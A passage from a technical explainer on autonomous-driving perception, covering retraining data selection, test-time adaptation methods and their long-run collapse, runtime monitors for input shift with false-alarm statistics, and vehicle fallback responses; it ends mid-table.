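Borghi and colleagues compare several rules for choosing which examples from a stream to keep when memory is too small for all of them. Reservoir sampling gives every example so far an equal chance of being kept, so in a driving stream the memory fills mostly with examples of cars. A class-balancing rule keeps room for rare classes such as tricycles.

Waymo described a loop of this kind in a 2025 account of its AI. Software called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's recordings. The company then generates better alternatives as training data and tests the improved system in simulation before release.

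### Errors that the model does not flag

A common way to select recordings for retraining is to save the frames in which the model was unsure. Suppose a detector misses 300 pedestrians. In 200 cases it produces a box just below the confidence threshold, and in the other 100 it labels the pedestrian as a post with 95% confidence. A filter for low confidence finds only the first 200.

If retraining fixes 180 of the 200 misses that the filter selected, total misses fall from 300 to 120, or by 60%. On a test set chosen with the same filter, misses would fall from 200 to 20, or by 90%. The developer would overestimate the improvement, and the next round of selection would again leave out the 100 confident errors.

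Developers can use other signals to find some of the detector's confident errors. The lidar may show an upright object where the camera detector reports nothing. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 10 m, in the middle of an open road, that pedestrian was probably visible earlier. Hard braking and interventions by remote operators also point to frames worth checking. The developer should still have people fully label a random sample of frames, because every filter misses some errors. If one frame in 1,000 contains a confident error, a sample of 3,000 frames from separate scenes has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

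### Regression checks and staged release

A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, measure this with the negative flip rate, the share of examples that the original model got right and the changed model gets wrong. Suppose the old detector finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians and the new one finds 960. The new one may have found 35 that the old one missed and missed 25 that the old one found, a negative flip rate of 2.5%. If 20 of those 25 are wheelchair users, the developer should not release the new detector, even though it finds more pedestrians overall.

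After the tests on recordings, the new version can run on vehicles alongside the old one without controlling them. This exposes the new version to current input, but the test is still open-loop. The developer then lets the new version drive a few vehicles before the whole fleet, subject to any rules on software updates, and keeps the old version ready in case of problems.

### How test-time adaptation works

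The simplest method uses the normalisation layers that many networks contain. For each internal feature x, such a layer computes

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned. Suppose the edge of a pedestrian gives x = 0.7 by day, with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, so x̄ = 1. At night the same edge gives x = 0.3, so x̄ = −1, and the next layer may no longer respond to it. The software can recalculate μ and σ from the current batch of images. If the night images give μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, x̄ is 1 again.

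Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a second step, which adjusts γ and β to make the model's predictions more confident. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 60% post and 40% pedestrian has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.33. After predicting each batch, Tent calculates how H would change with γ and β and moves them a small step in the direction that lowers it. The change takes effect from the next batch.

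The easiest way to lower H for a single prediction is to give all the probability to the class that is already most probable, even if that class is wrong. Tent makes this harder by averaging H over a batch and changing only γ and β, which are less than 1% of the parameters and affect every prediction. On small photographs with severe artificial corruption, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recalculated statistics and 14.3% with Tent. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

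CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) presented in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, is meant for conditions that keep changing, such as a drive from sunshine into rain. It runs two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher predicts each image, and if the original model is unsure about it, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered versions. The student then trains to match the result. Afterwards the teacher's parameters θ′ move slightly towards the student's parameters θ:

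θ′ₜ₊₁ = αθ′ₜ + (1 − α)θₜ₊₁

With the usual α of 0.999, each update moves the teacher's weights a thousandth of the way toward the student's. Finally, CoTTA resets a small random share of the student's parameters to their original values to keep the student from forgetting what it learned in training.

### Driving results from 2025 and 2026

Tent and CoTTA now serve mainly as baselines. *FIND* (Li, Hu and Duan, 2026) compares them with newer methods on lidar detection. The detectors were trained on nuScenes or Waymo data, then adapted without labels to KITTI, the German dataset. The table gives average precision for cars, with boxes compared in 3D.

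| Method | From nuScenes | From Waymo | Time per point cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.8 | 26.7 | – |
| Tent | 19.3 | 34.6 | 88 ms |
| CoTTA | 47.6 | 35.3 | 179 ms |
| DUO | 50.1 | 62.4 | 158 ms |
| MOS | 51.1 | 64.2 | 3,088 ms |
| FIND | 54.7 | 67.1 | 194 ms |
| Trained on labelled KITTI data | 73.5 | 73.5 | – |

FIND splits the shape formed by the points in each predicted box into components, from the coarse outline to fine detail. A learned filter separates components whose strength is stable across objects from those whose strength varies, because the variable ones tend to differ more between sensors. One copy of the detector processes the points that the filter marks as reliable, and its detections serve as labels for a second copy. The second copy receives the same points with the variable components randomly strengthened or weakened, so it learns to rely less on those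 components.

The gains are large when both the place and the lidar change, but much smaller for artificial weather and sensor faults in KITTI itself, where FIND raised the average from 55.0 to 59.6. Li and colleagues warn that large changes in point density may require manual retuning.

End-to-end driving models need a signal besides entropy, because confident detections don't guarantee a good path. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds the car's own motion. At each frame, the method compares the car's position with the position the model predicted one frame earlier. It adjusts a few parameters to reduce both the entropy and the squared distance between the two positions. It keeps the update only if the adjusted model would have predicted the position better.

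They tested the method on nuScenes recordings with heavy artificial noise. For the driving model UniAD, noise raised the average path error from 0.94 to 1.38 m, and adaptation lowered it to 1.25 m. The collision rate, calculated from the planned paths, rose from 0.29% to 0.95% with noise and fell to 0.72% with adaptation. Across six models, adaptation recovered an average of 36.4% of the lost path accuracy and removed an average of 30.0% of the added collisions. The average recovery in path accuracy drops to 24.7% without one model that had lost only 2 cm of accuracy and recovered nearly all of it. The updates took an average of 20 ms per frame on a data-centre processor.

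Adaptation can increase collisions, as it did in two of the variants tested. Without the check that rejects bad updates, UniAD's collision rate was 0.96%, slightly higher than with no adaptation. When the software used only the car's motion and ignored entropy, the collision rate rose to 0.99% even though the path error improved, so a developer who monitored only the path error would have approved that variant.

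The motion signal may also be less useful when the model drives. A human drove the car in the nuScenes recordings, so its actual position contained information about good driving. A car under the model's control goes roughly where the model planned, so the planned and actual positions may match even when the plan is bad. Fang and colleagues describe a simulated closed-loop case in which adaptation prevented a collision, but most of their results come from recordings.

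*No Adaptation Without Observation* (2026), which labels individual lidar points, freezes the main network and adapts only small added modules. *Centaur* (2025) updates a planner to reduce its uncertainty about which group of possible paths to choose from. Each update uses several past frames.

### How adaptation fails on a long drive

At 20 frames per second, 64 successive frames from the shuttle cover 3.2 seconds of one street, so they lack the broad mix of scenes in a batch of 64 unrelated photographs. If the shuttle is waiting behind a bus, the recalculated μ and σ mostly describe the bus. Sójka and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they reordered test images so that the same classes appeared in succession. With recalculated statistics alone, average accuracy also fell when batches were smaller, from 46.4% with 64 images per batch to 42.1% with 10. Methods of this kind can also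 struggle when class frequencies change, according to *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026).

Errors can then reinforce themselves. Suppose the model gives a pedestrian in an unusual coat a 60% probability of being a post. Lowering the entropy raises that to 65%, and the next frame, which shows the same coat, raises it further. The update also changes how the model responds to other pedestrians, so it mislabels more of them as posts, and those wrong labels drive the next updates.

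To see the long-term effect of this, Press, Schneider and colleagues built a stream of 7.5 million photographs in which one kind of corruption gradually replaces another (*RDumb*, 2023). The stream would last 104 hours at 20 frames per second. The table compares accuracy on this stream, at medium difficulty, with accuracy on an earlier test a tenth as long.

| Method | Shorter test | Long stream |
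|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Recalculated statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

CoTTA nearly doubled the original accuracy in the shorter test but fell to less than half the original in the long one. EATA skips unreliable and repetitive images and penalises changes to important parameters. It was the only one of seven earlier methods with learned updates that stayed more accurate than the unadapted model, but it too fell below that level with a different type of network.

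RDumb is a deliberately simple baseline. It chooses images the way EATA does, but omits EATA's penalty and resets the whole model to its original parameters every 1,000 updates. With 64 images per update and 20 frames per second, it resets every 53 minutes. This limits how long damage can accumulate, but the car can still drive with a worsening model until the next reset.

Averaged teachers don't prevent collapse either. After n updates, the original parameters directly contribute only a fraction αⁿ of the teacher's parameters. With α = 0.999 and 20 updates per second, this fraction halves every 35 seconds and is 0.25% after five minutes. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their errors.

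Sójka and colleagues therefore froze the teacher at its original parameters. They tested CoTTA's training signal alone, without its resets, on a sequence of corrupted photographs. Accuracy with an averaged teacher was 27.3% over one pass and 7.9% over 20, compared with 28.8% and 31.3% with a frozen teacher. Freezing can also reduce accuracy. The complete CoTTA method scored 52.8% over 20 passes with an averaged teacher and large batches, but 35.4% with a frozen one. In a longer test, a very slowly changing teacher was more accurate than the frozen one over 20 passes but less accurate over 100.

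These experiments used image classifiers, and a driving model may collapse sooner, later or not at all. The driving results above don't show which, because Fang and colleagues reset their models after each short nuScenes scene. A developer should test adaptation for longer than the vehicle will ever drive between resets.

### What happens when adaptation is slower than the camera

Most tests of adaptation hold back the next image until the method has finished processing the current one. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023), images keep arriving while the method runs. The most recent finished version of the model predicts these images, and the method does not adapt to them.

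In their measurements, each Tent update took three times as long as the interval between batches. The shuttle receives a frame every 50 ms, so at the same ratio each update would take 150 ms. The last column of the table shows what happens if the shuttle's computer can run only one copy of the model.

| Frame arrives | With a second copy for predictions | With one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Adaptation starts | Adaptation starts |
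| 50 ms | Last finished version predicts | Frame lost |
| 100 ms | Last finished version predicts | Frame lost |
| 150 ms | Next adaptation starts, from the updated model | Next adaptation starts |

During a ten-second drive through a tunnel, the model would adapt to 67 of 200 frames. With only one copy of the model, the input rate would fall from 20 to 6.7 frames per second. At 10 m/s, the shuttle would then travel 1.5 m between processed frames instead of 0.5 m, so adapting to the tunnel would introduce a second shift, in the distance between frames. If the output for the first frame had to wait for the update, that output would take the whole 150 ms of permitted delay.

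The time limit changed the ranking of the 11 methods in the comparison. The table gives the error rates of six of them on severely corrupted photographs, with their ranks in brackets. SAR discards images that would give unreliable updates, and SHOT makes individual predictions more confident while keeping the predicted classes varied.

| Method | Stream waits | Stream continues |
|---|---|---|
| EATA | 52.0% (1) | 55.6% (1) |
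| SAR | 56.2% (2) | 63.4% (4) |
| Tent | 57.3% (3) | 61.6% (3) |
| SHOT | 59.9% (5) | 59.1% (2) |
| CoTTA | 61.5% (6) | 68.0% (7) |
| Recalculated statistics only | 66.7% (8) | 66.7% (6) |
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Fewer updates can help. When Alfarra and colleagues ran the corruptions one after another without resetting the model between them, methods that adapt to every image did better with the time limit than without it, because they updated less often and so overfitted less to the early corruptions.

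Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) object in *Tempora* that running a second copy of the model on a small computer takes extra resources. For streams with fixed deadlines, they use one copy, count every lost batch as wrong and multiply the share of batches processed by the accuracy on those batches. A method that processes a third of the batches must therefore triple the original accuracy to match the original score. The method that won most often without time limits lost in 211 of 240 timed comparisons, including some with softer limits. Counting every lost frame as wrong is harsh for driving, where a tracker can bridge short gaps, but it is more realistic for a vehicle with one processor than assuming that a second copy needs no extra resources.

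At 10 lidar sweeps per second, FIND could adapt to every second sweep, since it takes 194 ms each time. MOS takes 3,088 ms, so it could adapt to one sweep in 31. Li and colleagues measured these times on a powerful desktop graphics card, so a vehicle's computer could be slower.

### Transforming the input instead

If a new camera has twice the focal length in pixels, the software can halve the image's width and height to bring objects back to their size in the training data, without changing the model. PreFixer, from von Stein's *Improving Robustness for ADS* (2025), automates this idea by generating transformations that compensate for hardware changes such as a sensor swap.

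A transformation that the developer sets before release is easy to test, because it and the model form one unchanging system. However, it can't restore missing detail. For example, resizing an image from a low camera doesn't reveal what is hidden behind a parked car.

Generative models can attempt more complex repairs, but they are slow. DDA, one of the methods Alfarra and colleagues compared, uses an image generator to clean up each corrupted photograph. It lowered the error rate from 82.0% to 64.4% when the image stream waited for each update to finish. But each update took 810 times the interval between images, so the error rate stayed at 82.0% when the stream didn't wait. With a frame every 50 ms, DDA would repair one frame about every 40 seconds. An image generator could also remove a real pedestrian or add one that isn't there, so even a faster version would need testing for both errors.

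### Do tests before release cover a model that changes?

A car that updates its model while driving no longer runs the parameters that were tested before release, and its new parameters depend on the streets it has driven. Two cars with the same software version may then react differently to the same pedestrian, and investigators can't reproduce a crash unless the car saved its parameters. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* that when an adapting model forgets, it loses the ability to generalise that its developers validated before deployment.

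The argument for adaptation is that tests don't fully cover a fixed model either, once its input differs from the test data. Sreeram and colleagues accept that developers of safety-critical systems may train for the shifts they expect, but argue that nobody can cover all real conditions this way and that adaptation is for the remaining shifts. On this view, the developer should test the adaptation procedure as a whole, including its limits and resets, on many long and difficult streams.

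Whether that can work depends on how tightly the procedure limits the changes. Fang and colleagues keep each adapted parameter within 0.005 of a running average, but the average moves too, so the model can drift any distance from the original over time. A fixed limit around the original parameters would prevent this. Even then, several thousand parameters can change in more combinations than anyone can test. The check on each update also measures the car's predicted position rather than its risk of collision.

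Current evidence supports keeping the parameters fixed in a model that decides whether to brake for a pedestrian. Collapse is well documented, and neither FIND nor Fang and colleagues' method has shown stable results over hours of continuous driving. A developer can get some of the benefit of adaptation by storing several tested versions, such as one for day and one for night, and switching between them. The developer can also let a copy adapt without controlling the car, then put it through the normal regression tests before release.

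| Change in the input | Suitable route |
|---|---|
| A new camera or lidar, known in advance | A fixed input transformation, then retraining on recordings from the new sensor |
| A new town, a new season or a rare object | Retraining on labelled fleet recordings |
| Different class frequencies | Correcting the assumed frequencies, or retraining |
| A different correct output for the same input | Retraining with new labels, because unlabelled input doesn't contain the new answer |
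| Fog or sensor noise that lasts for minutes | A stored version tested for that condition, or adaptation with frequent resets if long closed-loop tests support it |

Retraining cannot help a shuttle that has already entered a bank of fog. If the shuttle has no version of the model tested for fog, it has to detect that its input has changed and adjust its driving.

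## Detecting changed input during operation

A shuttle that drives into fog needs a runtime monitor, which checks the model's inputs, internal activations or outputs and signals when the model may be unreliable. The simplest monitors don't need machine learning.

### Checks that need no learning

The table lists possible checks for the imaginary shuttle. The pixel and point limits are examples, and a real team would set its own from its recordings.

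| Check | Example rule | Fault it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Frames arrive 45–55 ms apart, and no result is older than 150 ms when the planner uses it | Dropped frames, overload |
| Repeated data | No two successive frames or sweeps are identical | A frozen sensor with fresh timestamps |
| Resolution | Every image is 1920 × 1080 | A wrong camera setting |
| Exposure | Fewer than 5% of pixels are completely black or white | Low sun, a failed exposure control |
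| Lens blockage | No part of the image stays the same for 5 s while the shuttle moves | Mud or a raindrop on the lens |
| Point count | Each lidar beam returns at least half its usual number of points | Dead beams, dense fog |

The check for repeated data works because sensor noise makes two real frames differ even when the shuttle is parked. The blockage check relies on the street moving through the picture while dirt stays in place. It has to ignore the sky and any part of the shuttle that the camera can see, since these hardly change either. An open square returns few lidar points even in clear air, so the minimum number of points should depend on the place.

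Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) conclude in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that such signal checks are good at finding sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but not new kinds of object. For example, a sharp, well-exposed picture of a pedestrian in a costume passes every check in the table.

Even visibility is hard to monitor in practice. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by the US road safety regulator, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, of Teslas using the company's camera-only driver assistance system. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's software for detecting degraded camera images either missed conditions such as glare and airborne dust or warned the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three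 of the nine. Because the regulator selected crashes in poor visibility, these crashes don't show how often the software works.

### Where a monitor can look

Ferreira and colleagues divide monitors into internal and external. An internal monitor is part of the model, which is trained to output an uncertainty estimate or reject an input, so changing the monitor means retraining the model. An external monitor is a separate component, so a separate safety team can develop it. It can use the model's inputs, activations or outputs, or data from other sensors.

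The confidence score is the easiest output to check, but neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence because the usual last step only rescales the outputs to add up to one. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for lidar detectors, also notes that a missed object may leave no candidate box, and so no score to check. Running the model several times with random parts switched off gives a better measure of uncertainty, but ten runs need about ten times the computation.

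A monitor can also compare the detector's outputs across frames. If a pedestrian is detected in one frame, missing from the next and detected again in the third, the detector probably made an error in at least one of them. This check needs little computation, but it can't find a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame.

Comparing sensors helps developers find confident errors in recordings, and it can also reveal such a miss on the road. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a camera model's output with lidar points or with a second camera. These monitors work for tasks that involve geometry, such as detection, but a lidar can't confirm that a traffic light is red. Two sensors can also fail together, for example in dense fog, which degrades both cameras and lidar.

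### Distance and density in feature space

Comparing raw pixels with the training data works poorly because moving the camera a few centimetres changes most pixel values. Many monitors therefore use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which should be similar for similar scenes. Tampuu and colleagues calculated their activation distances for the model car from such vectors.

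A simple score is the cosine similarity between the new image's feature vector f and the average f̄ of the training vectors:

c = (f · f̄) / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It is quick to compute, but averaging the training vectors can hide the structure of the data. Suppose all daytime images have the vector (1, 0), all night images have (0, 1), and the training data contain equal numbers of each. The average is (0.5, 0.5). An ordinary daytime image then scores 0.71, while an image with the vector (1, 1), which resembles nothing in the training data, scores 1, the maximum.

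Density models avoid this by estimating how densely the training vectors fill each region of feature space. A Gaussian mixture model describes the vectors as several clouds that can overlap, here one for day and one for night, and gives a low density to the space between them. A normalising flow learns a reversible transformation that turns the training vectors into a single standard bell-shaped cloud, where density is easy to calculate. It can represent more complicated shapes than a mixture.

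### A benchmark of vision foundation models

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compares five methods of scoring feature vectors to detect changed input, including average similarity, mixture models and flows. The vectors came from four vision foundation models (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO), which are large networks trained on broad collections of images. None of the monitors needed access to the driving model.

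The normal images came mainly from Cityscapes, a dataset of German and other European streets. The shifted images contained unfamiliar objects, different weather or light, or both. Keser and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to accept 95% of normal images, then counted how many shifted images the monitor also accepted. Lower numbers in the table are better. The monitors in both columns use normalising flows.

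| Shifted images | Accepted with Grounding DINO | Accepted with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 37% |
| Artificially inserted objects | 2% | 43% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |
| Indian streets | 0% | 0% |

Grounding DINO was better overall but worse in real rain. Its perfect result on artificial rain would have been a poor predictor of its performance in real rain, because the artificial rain appeared as drops on the lens, while the real recordings showed only a wet street and falling rain.

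The scoring method mattered as much as the features. With Grounding DINO's features, the monitor accepted 2% of the images with inserted objects when it used a flow and 83% when it used average similarity. Monitors that used a driving model's own output did badly on real obstacles, and one based on the output's entropy accepted 88% of the images that contained them.

To test monitors on real rain and snow, Keser and colleagues added clear-weather images from the same dataset to the normal set, so that a monitor could not succeed just by recognising a different camera. They did not do this for the Indian images, so part of the perfect result on those images may come from the camera rather than the streets.

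A threshold that accepts 95% of normal images rejects the other 5%. At the shuttle camera's 20 frames per second, that averages one false alarm every second.

### An unusual frame, a changed stream and a wrong output

A monitor can address three different questions, and the answer to one can be yes while the others are no.

| Question | What can answer it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is this frame unusual? | Distance or density for one frame | A lorry carries a boat, and the detector finds it correctly |
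| Has the stream changed? | Statistics over many frames | A clinic opens and more wheelchair users appear, all of familiar appearance |
| Is the model wrong? | Labels, other sensors or later frames | The detector labels a pedestrian in an ordinary coat as a post |

Many studies test whether monitors detect unusual input, then recommend them for catching wrong outputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge monitors by whether they reject wrong outputs. In their experiments, high scores for detecting unusual images could give a false impression of safety, and the monitor that detected unusual images best was not always the best at finding errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to aircraft landing by camera, also distinguishes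 between detecting unusual input and detecting wrong outputs.

Suppose a vehicle records 10,000 frames, of which 500 are unusual. The model is wrong on 20% of the unusual frames (100 errors) and 3% of the others (285 errors). Even a perfect detector, which flags all 500 unusual frames and no others, would find only 100 of the 385 errors, or 26%, and 80% of its alarms would be for frames that the model handled correctly.

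Keser and colleagues' results show that an image's unfamiliarity can be only loosely related to segmentation error. Their best monitor rejected all the Indian images, yet a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes still reached an average overlap of 43.6% on them. When the researchers kept only the most familiar quarter of these images, the overlap rose to 49.4%. The familiar images were easier on average, but discarding the rest removed only a small part of the error.

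Researchers have begun to build monitors that detect increases in a model's error rather than any change in its input. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that is meant to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model worse. It needs no labels, but its guarantees hold only under assumptions about how the distribution changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's error has risen too far above its normal level, with a limit on the probability of a false alarm. Both methods assess the stream as a whole, so they can't identify individual frames where the detector misses a pedestrian.

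### False alarms at ten frames per second

A monitor running at 10 frames per second checks 36,000 frames an hour. If its false-alarm rate is 1% per frame, it raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. To raise only one in ten hours, its rate would have to be about 0.0003% per frame.

Waiting for three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm prevents fewer false alarms than it would if frames were independent, because a shadow that triggers the monitor in one frame is usually still there in the next. If frames were independent and 1% were flagged, three in a row would occur with a probability of about 0.01³, or one in a million, which gives one false alarm every 28 hours. Suppose instead that 1% of frames are still flagged overall, but each flagged frame has a 99% chance of being followed by another. The 360 flagged frames per hour then form about 3.6 groups averaging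 100 frames, and nearly all of these groups last for at least three frames. The monitor therefore raises about 3.5 false alarms an hour, about 100 times as many as with independent frames.

Dependence also makes the false-alarm rate harder to measure. If successive values have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation fades by the same factor with each further frame, then n frames contain about as much information about the average as

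n_eff ≈ n (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent frames. With ρ = 0.99, an hour's 36,000 frames are worth 36,000 × 0.01 / 1.99, or about 181. For a measured rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points with 36,000 independent frames and 0.74 points with 181. After an hour of testing, the true rate could easily be 2%, which would mean 720 flagged frames an hour instead of 360.

Here ρ is the correlation of the monitor's alarms, not of the pixels, and a developer has to estimate it from the recordings. The formula is optimistic for real drives because weather can last all day, while the formula's correlation is almost gone after a minute with ρ = 0.99 at 10 frames per second. Ten one-hour drives on different days are therefore better evidence than one ten-hour drive.

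### Sequential tests for a changed stream

A test for a changed stream has to run continuously, so false alarms accumulate. If a developer tests for a shift every day and accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 97% if the tests are independent. Sequential tests instead limit the risk of a false alarm over the whole period.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for changed input in robots that repeat a task. After each repetition, a small neural network receives two images in random order, one from that repetition and one from earlier recordings that it hasn't trained on, and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, it will be right half the time, however good it is. The network then also trains on the new image, so it can learn to recognise shifts that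 nobody anticipated.

The software turns the guesses into a running score. If S_n is the number of correct guesses after n episodes, the score is

M_n = e^(S_n) / ((1 + e) / 2)^n

The score starts at 1. Each correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong guess by 0.54. Without a shift, correct and wrong guesses are equally likely, so the factors average 1 and the expected score stays at 1. A process with this property is called a martingale. A non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1/C probability of ever reaching a value C, according to a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob. Luo and colleagues raise the alarm when the score reaches 100, so the risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the test runs.

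Luo and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to steer along a runway. The training images showed mornings and afternoons, and the new ones showed evenings that gradually became darker. The method detected the shift in all 100 trials, after 14.5 episodes on average. An earlier martingale test needed 161 episodes and missed the shift in 34 trials. In 300 trials without a shift, their method raised two false alarms (0.67%).

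The second test used a real robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and docks at a visual target. After each docking, the researchers stuck another white strip over the target, imitating paint chipping off. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot failed to dock at episode 30. Two earlier methods gave no alarm before the failure. The researchers ran a single sequence and increased the damage until the robot failed, so the test doesn't show how often an alarm precedes a failure elsewhere.

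The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that without a shift, every order of the episodes is equally likely. Images within an episode violate this because they resemble each other, so the method takes only one from each. For the shuttle, an episode should probably be a whole day. If it were an hour, the test would report every evening as a shift. Days also vary with the seasons, so the test would correctly report winter as a change whether or not the detector works in snow.

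The formula also limits how fast the test can be. Even if every guess is correct, the score takes 13 episodes to reach 100, which is almost two weeks with one image per day. If 75% of guesses are correct, it takes about 35 days. Below 62%, the score tends to shrink, so a slight shift may never raise an alarm. Several vehicles can supply more episodes per day, but shuttles in the same town share the weather, so their episodes are not fully exchangeable. Luo and colleagues state that the method is for gradual change, not for stopping a robot when something unusual suddenly appears.

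The test detects a shift more slowly after a long period without one. During that period, half the guesses are wrong, and the score typically falls to about 0.000006 after 100 episodes. The score then needs 44 correct guesses in a row to reach 100, instead of 13. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) addresses this problem in related tests and reports that the median delay of one existing test grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal samples.

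*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) instead controls the average time until a false alarm. This suits a fleet that will run for years and can tolerate an occasional false alarm. The method also updates the assumed type of shift as it runs. In its experiments, 30 normal examples were enough to control false alarms, although the mathematical guarantee is only approximate for small sets. The experiments used data from other fields, such as notes written by a medical AI system, so the method still needs testing on driving data.

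### A fixed limit on distance from the training data

Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, propose a stricter rule. The system must stop or hand control to a person when its input is more than a set distance from the training data. A regulator could easily check compliance, and the rule doesn't require listing every possible cause of the shift.

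Sikar and Garcez tested how to detect changed input to a network that steers a simulated car. They made recorded images brighter or darker by adding or subtracting the same amount from every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The steering remained good with changes of up to 40, was barely usable when they added 80, and failed when they added 120. They prefer to measure the distance between two images by the overlap of their histograms, which count how many pixels have each value. The overlap is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. They set the limit at 0.40.

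Their own results show the weakness of this limit. Across 20 random pairs of images from the same track, the overlap already ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 without any change in brightness. With a change of 40 in either direction, which they consider safe, it was below 0.40 in 14 of 40 comparisons. With a change of 80, it was always below 0.40. The rule would therefore have stopped the car in every case with the larger change, but also in about a third of the cases with the smaller change, when the steering was still good.

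The limit would also miss dangers that have little effect on brightness. A pedestrian 40 pixels tall and 15 wide covers 600 of the 2.07 million pixels in the shuttle's image, so she changes the overlap by at most 0.0003. Moving every pixel to a random position would make the image useless without changing the histogram.

A better distance measure reduces these problems but doesn't remove them, because error doesn't always rise with distance. In the model-car study, for example, the skipped frames were easy to detect but did little harm to the steering.

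A developer can test whether a distance limit makes sense by grouping labelled recordings according to their distance from the training data and measuring the error in each group. If the error rises steadily with distance, the developer can set the limit where the error becomes unacceptable. If the error is 3% near the training data, 9% at a medium distance and 4% far away, no single limit will separate safe from unsafe input. Even a steady rise is evidence only for the kinds of shift in the recordings, so a limit tested on changes in brightness may not work for snow.

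### Choosing a threshold and testing the monitor

The developer should set the threshold according to how many false alarms the service can tolerate. If the shuttle's operator accepts one false alarm in ten hours, for example, the developer runs the monitor on normal drives, counts flagged frames less than ten seconds apart as one alarm, and raises the threshold until alarms are no more frequent than that. The developer then has to confirm the result on separate drives. If false alarms occur independently, 30 hours without one are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten hours.

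Next, the developer measures how many of the detector's errors the monitor flags at that threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of threshold selection, defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones. The test should include shifts that played no part in choosing the features, scoring method or threshold. The figures below are invented.

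| Condition | Used to tune the monitor | Detector errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | Yes | 92% |
| Dirty lens | Yes | 88% |
| Snow | No | 61% |
| Low sun | No | 35% |
| Pedestrians in costume | No | 8% |

The monitor flags an average of 90% of errors in the conditions used for tuning and 35% in the others. The 35% figure is the better estimate for a shift the developer hasn't thought of, although three conditions are too few for a precise estimate. If the developer now lowers the threshold to catch more errors in low sun, low sun becomes a tuning condition, and the next test needs a new condition in its place.

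Mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how the vehicle drives, but missing a pedestrian can kill someone. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the monitor in the complete system. In a simulator, the developer can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the crashes it prevented, the crashes that still happened and the unnecessary interventions. The monitor should run on the shuttle's own computer in these tests because it takes processing time from the detector and can add delay.

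A correct warning can also come too late. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how long its system takes, after an obscuring condition first comes into view, to recognise the condition, alert the driver and disengage. A shuttle developer could measure the same intervals. If a monitor needs one second of flagged frames before it raises an alarm, a shuttle moving at 50 km/h travels 14 m in that time, in addition to the 18 m it needs to stop. NHTSA also asks Tesla which conditions its system cannot recognise. A similar list for the shuttle in the table would start with pedestrians in costume.

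## Choosing what the vehicle does when its input is unreliable

When a monitor warns that the shuttle has driven into fog, the shuttle still has to choose a response, and even stopping can be dangerous. Sinha and colleagues argue that developers should judge the whole robot by whether its safeguards keep a perception error from becoming a system failure. The table lists five responses, from mildest to most severe.

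| Response | When it is suitable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on another sensor | One sensor has failed, and the developer has tested the system without it | Fog or dirt may affect the remaining sensors too |
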